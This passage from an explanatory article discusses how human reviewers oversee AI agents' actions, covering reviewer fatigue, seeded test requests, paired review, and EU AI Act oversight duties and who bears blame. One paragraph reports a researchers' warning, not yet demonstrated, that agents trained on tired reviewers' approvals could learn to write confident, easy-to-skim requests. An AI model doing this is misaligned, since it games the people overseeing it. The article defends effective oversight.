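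A clean record has to be long before it justifies retiring a rule. If auditors find no harm in n requests, the true share of harmful ones could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is 5 per cent after 60 harmless requests and 1 per cent after 300. At 1 per cent, a two-minute check is still worthwhile if a mistake would lose the team more than 200 minutes of work. The team could reasonably retire a rule about temporary files at that point, but not one about the only copies of customer data.

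To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes work over several people. These are proposals from a position paper, based on earlier research rather than results from agent queues. Airport screening offers a rough guide to how long a review session should last. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, mentions a study of checkpoint screeners whose detection declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. The specialists who read mammograms showed no such decline over 200 cases, so the right limit depends on the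 work. Under Screen A, an hourly batch takes each reviewer about 14 minutes, which is within the airport limit, but with three batches a day, each would take about 36 minutes.

If two reviewers each catch 85 per cent of errors independently and either can block an action, together they will catch almost 98 per cent. But each may read less carefully because the other is there, and Becker and colleagues report that studies of paired searchers disagree about whether pairing reduces misses of rare targets. Reviewing everything twice would also double the 3.6 hours a day that Screen A needs, so it makes sense to reserve a second reviewer for severe and permanent actions.

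Reviewers also need to know the work they are judging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the seven most proficient programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups are tiny, but the pattern supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice that reviewers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, someone who approves changes to backups should sometimes restore a backup by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against choosing reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved, and against targets that reward speed.

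A reviewer who misses a single test needs a short break at most, because even one with a true catch rate of 85 per cent will miss one about every six working days. The team should also be careful about assuming that its changes caused a better score. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 tests, take more breaks and then catch 17 of 20, luck could explain the improvement, especially since the team acted because the first score was unusually low.

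Undetected carelessness can also affect the agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on people's approvals, an approval by a tired reviewer will count as a success. Agents might then learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. Nobody has demonstrated this effect in a review queue, but a team can guard against it by leaving approvals from periods when reviewers were failing tests out of the training data.

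### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and essential services. An agent that rejects job applicants probably falls into this category, while one that tidies a software team's servers usually doesn't.

Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties fall on the company that provides the system, not on the individual overseer.

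Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The EU passed the Act in 2024 and set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

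Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. A company could appoint a trained person, give them a stop button and send them 400 requests a day. People could disagree about whether that was effective oversight, and the company's test results would be some of the best evidence for either side.

### Who gets the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that such policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

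Passi and Singh apply a similar argument to AI agents. They describe users as "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others had more power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with two minutes, a long queue and only a bare command to look at fits this description, because the company chose the screen, the staffing and the software, but the log shows the reviewer's name beside the approval.

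This is a reason to give duties to organisations as well as reviewers, not to abandon review. Article 26 partly does this by requiring that reviewers have authority and support. Passi and Singh also want deployers to set aside paid time for oversight, decide in advance who can halt an agent or cancel its credentials, and secure the right to inspect a vendor's records after an incident.

Seeded tests could help either side of a dispute. An employer might discipline a reviewer for missing a handful of tests, though that would rarely be enough statistical evidence to justify it. But if the tests had shown for months that reviewers were catching three of every 20 harmful requests, and the company hadn't changed the queue, it would be hard to blame the reviewer who approved the next one.
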